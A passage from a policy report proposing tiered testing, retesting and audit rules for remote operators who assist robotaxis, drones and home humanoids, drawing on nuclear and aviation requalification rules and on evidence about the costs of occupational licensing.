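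Testing operators before they practice adds almost no work, because it only changes the order of a training day. There is more reason to do it with fallback operators than with pilots, since a fallback operator gets no briefing before a real request. If the company takes operators off duty after a poor first attempt, some will study the night before. The company can limit this by giving the test without notice on a day within a period of several weeks.

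The requirement for supervised return after a lapse needs more adjustment. The 40 hours that a returning reactor operator works under supervision would do little to restore a robot operator's rarely used skills. With the assumptions used earlier for the retest interval (0.2 emergencies a month and 150 working hours a month), the chance of meeting an emergency in 40 hours is about 5 per cent. A returning operator should rehearse the rare cases first, then handle some ordinary requests with a colleague watching, to learn what changed on the screen while they were away.

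Of these requirements, robot companies most need tests of a whole team under a heavy workload, which the rules for remote staff neglect most. Reactor crews take scenario tests together, but each crew deals with one plant, while a robotaxi team would have to practise handling a queue of requests from different cars. The company could replay the requests from a day like the San Francisco blackout in a copy of its dispatch software and measure how long each car waited.

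California comes close to requiring this. A company must describe how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft with the changes marked, also contains wording that would have made companies state the response time and the number and location of staff for stopped vehicles. The corresponding passage in the adopted rule mentions only the roles and responsibilities of staff. A drill would measure that response time. It could also check whether, when an emergency official tells a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, the company sends the order to its fleet within the two minutes California allows.

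As with drone coordinators, the company would need to repeat the test whenever each person had many more vehicles to look after.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an airliner or a reactor, a robot may get new software every few weeks, and each update can remove some failures and introduce others. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the operator remembers all of their training.

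Rules for handling change could also help. US nuclear requalification programmes must keep operators informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve changes to a self-driving vehicle before anyone uses them, and the vehicle's keeper must immediately report changes of staff. The authorities could ask about training when they receive these reports.

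California's testing rules are stricter about vehicles than about remote staff. Before a company can apply to change the operating parameters of a driverless test permit, it must normally have driven at least 25,000 autonomous miles with a test driver on board. The rules require no comparable practice for remote staff. In-car test drivers must receive instruction suited to their experience and the maturity of the technology, and the California DMV could sensibly have extended this requirement to remote staff.

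Retesting everyone after every update would be impractical. A company could retest operators only when an update changes what they see, how the robot responds to their commands, or which situations make the robot ask for help. For example, if an update changes how the robot's hand lets go of things, people who steer the hand should retake the tasks that involve letting go. The company will sometimes misjudge an update, so it should also watch for sudden changes in the mix of help requests.

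Staff turnover is a second difference. Pilots and reactor operators often stay in the profession for decades, long enough to justify a long training course. California regulators expected remote assistants to join and leave companies often. If 6 per cent of a team left each month, fewer than half of new recruits would remain for their first yearly retest (0.94^12 ≈ 48 per cent). Such a company would depend heavily on its first test and early checks.

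High turnover is also a reason to let operators take their results to a new employer. Reactor operators can't do this with their licences, but a robot operator could carry a record of tests passed and cases handled. The new employer would still have to test them on its own robot but could skip the basics.

The third difference is that one person serves many machines. A captain who misunderstands stalls endangers one aircraft at a time, but an assistant who wrongly believes that cars may pass a school bus once the children are on the pavement can misdirect several cars in a week. Assistants also can't be licensed for a single site, as reactor operators are, because nobody can qualify separately for each of 5,000 kitchens. The test has to use unfamiliar places.

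The operators of a large robot fleet make far more decisions than a reactor's operators do, so a company that reviews those decisions can find a common mistake within weeks.

### If the robot can stop safely, why license anyone?

Some robots can reach a safe state without human help. One argument against licensing their fallback operators is that, if this always works, a person who steps in afterwards has no safety role, and a licence would only add cost. The NRC accepts similar reasoning in Part 53, which drops individual licences for operators at reactors whose safety doesn't depend on them.

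The argument holds for the stop itself but not for what comes next, because the person may set the robot moving again and a stopped robot can also do harm by being in the way. Whether the person needs a test therefore depends on how much harm a wrong action or a late one could do.

| Task | If the operator is wrong | If the operator is late |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a cleaning robot which way leads out from under a bed | It gets stuck again | The floor stays dirty |
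| Reading a smudged label for a warehouse robot | A parcel goes to the wrong town | A parcel leaves a day later |
| Telling a stopped robotaxi whether a school bus is loading | The car may hit a child | The car blocks a lane |
| Moving a robotaxi out of a fire engine's way | The car may hit a firefighter | The fire spreads |
| Guiding a humanoid's hand as it lifts a pan of hot oil | Someone may get burned | The oil may catch fire |

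The objection holds for the first two tasks, so there is no legal reason to license anyone to do them. The school bus question requires careful judgement but leaves time for it, so the operator's test should reward thoroughness over speed. The last two tasks require both speed and accuracy. They also require enough staff, which testing individual operators cannot guarantee.

A company may reply that its robot would refuse dangerous advice. It could test this by giving the robot wrong answers on purpose on a closed course. By the same arithmetic as for operators, 299 refusals in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot accepts fewer than 1 per cent of such answers. The test would have to include scenes that confuse the robot's sensors, because those are the scenes in which it requests help. A company that passed could reasonably argue for a lighter standard for its staff.

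Aviation also has a precedent for testing people who only advise. The Code of Federal Regulations requires US airline dispatchers to complete recurrent ground training and a competence check.

### What licences cost

Economists have good evidence that occupational licensing raises wages and keeps people out of licensed jobs. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that licensing was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages in the United States. Government certification, which still lets uncertified people do the job, had a much smaller effect. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared areas on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17 to 27 per cent on average.

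The evidence that licensing improves the work is weaker. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House review, reported that most studies found no gain in quality or safety, though quality is hard to measure. One exception is *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Anderson, Brown and colleagues, which found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent.

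These findings are strong evidence against entry requirements that have little to do with the task, such as Germany's engineering qualification. They are weaker evidence against repeated practical checks, because many of the licences studied require an exam at the start of a career and no later test of skill. An exam taken 15 years ago may well have little effect on how well someone works today.

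Drone employers already struggle to find people. Weitering (2026) reported in *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch Ahead of BVLOS Launch* that defence work is drawing experienced staff away from civilian companies. Maintenance technicians with basic skills start at about $60,000 to $70,000, while those who add fault diagnosis, knowledge of composite airframes and a Part 107 certificate can earn up to $90,000. The higher pay reflects all three qualifications, so it doesn't show how much the certificate adds on its own.

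Bitkom complains that Germany has stalled in moving driverless vehicles from testing to regular service while other countries advance faster, and it wants rules that are cheaper to follow. The staff rules may have contributed, but so may the approval process, the technology and the market, and Bitkom does not separate their effects.

Government fees need not be a serious barrier. California charges $50 to add up to 10 vehicles and 20 in-car test drivers to a company's testing permit. The main costs are staff time away from work, examiners' pay and building good scenarios. Building scenarios is hardest on small companies, because a team of five needs nearly as many as a team of 500.

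Company certification with an outside audit would avoid much of this cost. The company would test its own staff on its own equipment, and an outside auditor would check the grading. Proposed Part 108 includes company certification but no outside audit. The supervisor responsible for training may therefore have a reason to pass staff who are needed to fill shifts.

According to eCFR, nuclear plants must keep operators' written examinations, including the answers, and records of their operating tests until the licence comes up for renewal. Robot companies could keep recordings of tests, which an auditor could mark again remotely. If one pass in ten were undeserved, an auditor who checked 30 passes at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one undeserved pass.

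The nuclear rules also allow someone other than the plant's owner to run the requalification programme, if it is similar to the one the rules describe and the NRC approves it. Small robot companies could share a programme on the same terms and split the cost of the scenarios.

If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who marks recordings also sees only the scenarios the company selected. The regulator should therefore assign the auditor and add some scenarios. Even then, an outsider may not know the robot well. For airlines, CustomsMobile's *§ 121.440* addresses this problem by requiring the check pilot on a captain's line check to be currently qualified on both the aircraft and the route. Few outsiders will be currently qualified on any one company's humanoid, so a qualified company assessor may have to run the test while the outsider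 watches and decides the result.

Company certification with an outside audit seems right for most remote work. An outside examiner is worth the extra cost when an operator controlling the robot by hand could directly injure someone.

### A proposed three-tier standard

This report proposes the standard below, which no regulator has adopted. The standard sorts work by the harm it could cause, regardless of job title. For example, telling a stopped car that a school bus isn't loading belongs in Tier 2 because the car starts moving based on that answer.

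| | Tier 1: advice to a stopped robot | Tier 2: approval of a risky movement | Tier 3: direct control near people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | 20 recorded requests, 5 of which the operator should pass to someone more senior | 20 scenes for each type of request, on the operator's usual screen; 10 are dangerous | 12 tasks, some on a simulator and some on a real robot, including a lost connection, a person walking in and a choice between ways of stopping |
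| Pass mark | 18 correct, including all 5 referrals | All 10 dangerous movements refused, and at most 2 safe ones | No contact with the dummy person, the right way of stopping every time, and at least 10 tasks finished |
| Recency rule | Handled or rehearsed the type of request in the past 6 months | Had a reviewed case or a rehearsal of each type in the past 3 months | Controlled the robot and rehearsed an emergency in the past 30 days |
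| Retest interval | 12 months | 6 months, plus 5 unannounced scenes a month | 3 months |
| Examiner | The company, which keeps the records for inspection | A company assessor from another team; an outside auditor re-marks a sample | An outside examiner for the first test and one retest a year; a company assessor for the others |

In Tiers 2 and 3, the examiner scores the first attempt, before any briefing or practice. Some Tier 3 tasks start halfway through, and the operator must say what is near the robot before moving anything. Tier 3 operators must also hold a Tier 2 certificate, because direct control involves the same judgements about when to move.

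An operator who fails stops doing that type of work the same day and returns after retraining and passing on new scenes. Meanwhile, they may do lower-tier work. An operator who doesn't meet the recency rule returns by rehearsing the rare cases and then working under supervision. After a software update, operators retake only the tasks it affects. The whole team does an overload drill twice a year, and again whenever the number of robots per person rises by more than a fifth. The team passes if it answers urgent requests within the times assumed in the company's safety argument.

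The intervals rest on better evidence than the pass marks. Studies of movement skills found an average loss of accuracy over three months, which supports a short interval for Tier 3, and the CPR trial supports monthly rehearsal. Tier 2 depends more on judgement, which may fade faster, so it gets unannounced scenes between the six-monthly tests. No comparable evidence supports yearly tests for Tier 1. They are proposed because testing once a year costs little and mistakes in Tier 1 do little damage.

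The pass marks are judgements. Tier 2 limits refusals of safe movements because an operator could otherwise pass by refusing everything. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If two of the five unannounced scenes each month are dangerous, an operator certified for one type of request faces 44 dangerous scenes in a year, counting both tests. An operator who refused all 44 could still, at 95 per cent confidence, approve up to about 6.6 per cent of dangerous movements. This uncertainty is a further reason to have a second person agree to the most serious decisions.

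A regulator should let companies change these numbers if they have evidence, as the FAA lets airlines do under its Advanced Qualification Program. The Tier 3 interval could be longer if first attempts after six months were as good as those after three, but would have to be shorter if scores had dropped sharply by three months.

### One home-robot operator's year

The following example describes what the first year under the proposed standard might look like for an operator who helps a company's humanoids in private homes. She identifies objects for them (Tier 1), approves movements such as carrying a hot dish past a person (Tier 2), and sometimes takes control of their arms (Tier 3).

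| Date | What happens | What she may do next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | She passes the first test in all three tiers, with an outside examiner for Tier 3 | All three kinds of work |
| 9 April | She passes the Tier 3 retest | All three |
| 4 May | An update makes the robot's hand let go more slowly | Tiers 1 and 2, until she passes the tasks that involve letting go |
| 6 May | She passes them | All three |
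| 6 July | She passes the Tier 3 retest, but in the Tier 2 test she lets the robot carry a kettle past a half-hidden toddler | Tier 1 only |
| 9 July | After retraining, she passes a new set of Tier 2 scenes | All three |
| 20 July to 14 September | She takes leave | |
| 15 September | She returns more than 30 days after her last rehearsal | Tiers 1 and 2 |
| 17 September | She has rehearsed the emergencies and worked under supervision | All three |
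| 2 October | She passes the Tier 3 retest | All three |
| 18 November | Her team has a drill in which a network fault stops 200 robots at once | All three |
| 29 December | She passes all three tests, with an outside examiner for Tier 3 | All three |

Rules like California's don't require a retest, so under them the company would probably not have found out in July that she misses partly hidden people, unless a real robot had encountered one.

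The operator's one miss in ten dangerous scenes in July could be a lapse or a habit, and the assessor can't tell which from that test alone. Her results on the unannounced scenes since January would help. If she also missed a child behind a door in March, the retraining should concentrate on searching the edges of the picture. If she made no other mistakes, a shorter refresher might be enough.

The standard would take up only about 20 hours of her time in an ordinary year, or 1.1 per cent of 1,800 working hours. This assumes that a Tier 1 or Tier 2 test takes an hour, a Tier 3 test an hour and a half, a monthly rehearsal 20 minutes, an unannounced scene three minutes and a team drill two hours. A colleague who worked only in Tier 1 would need about five hours, mostly for the drills. Building realistic scenes and revising them after updates would probably cost the company more than the operators'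 time.
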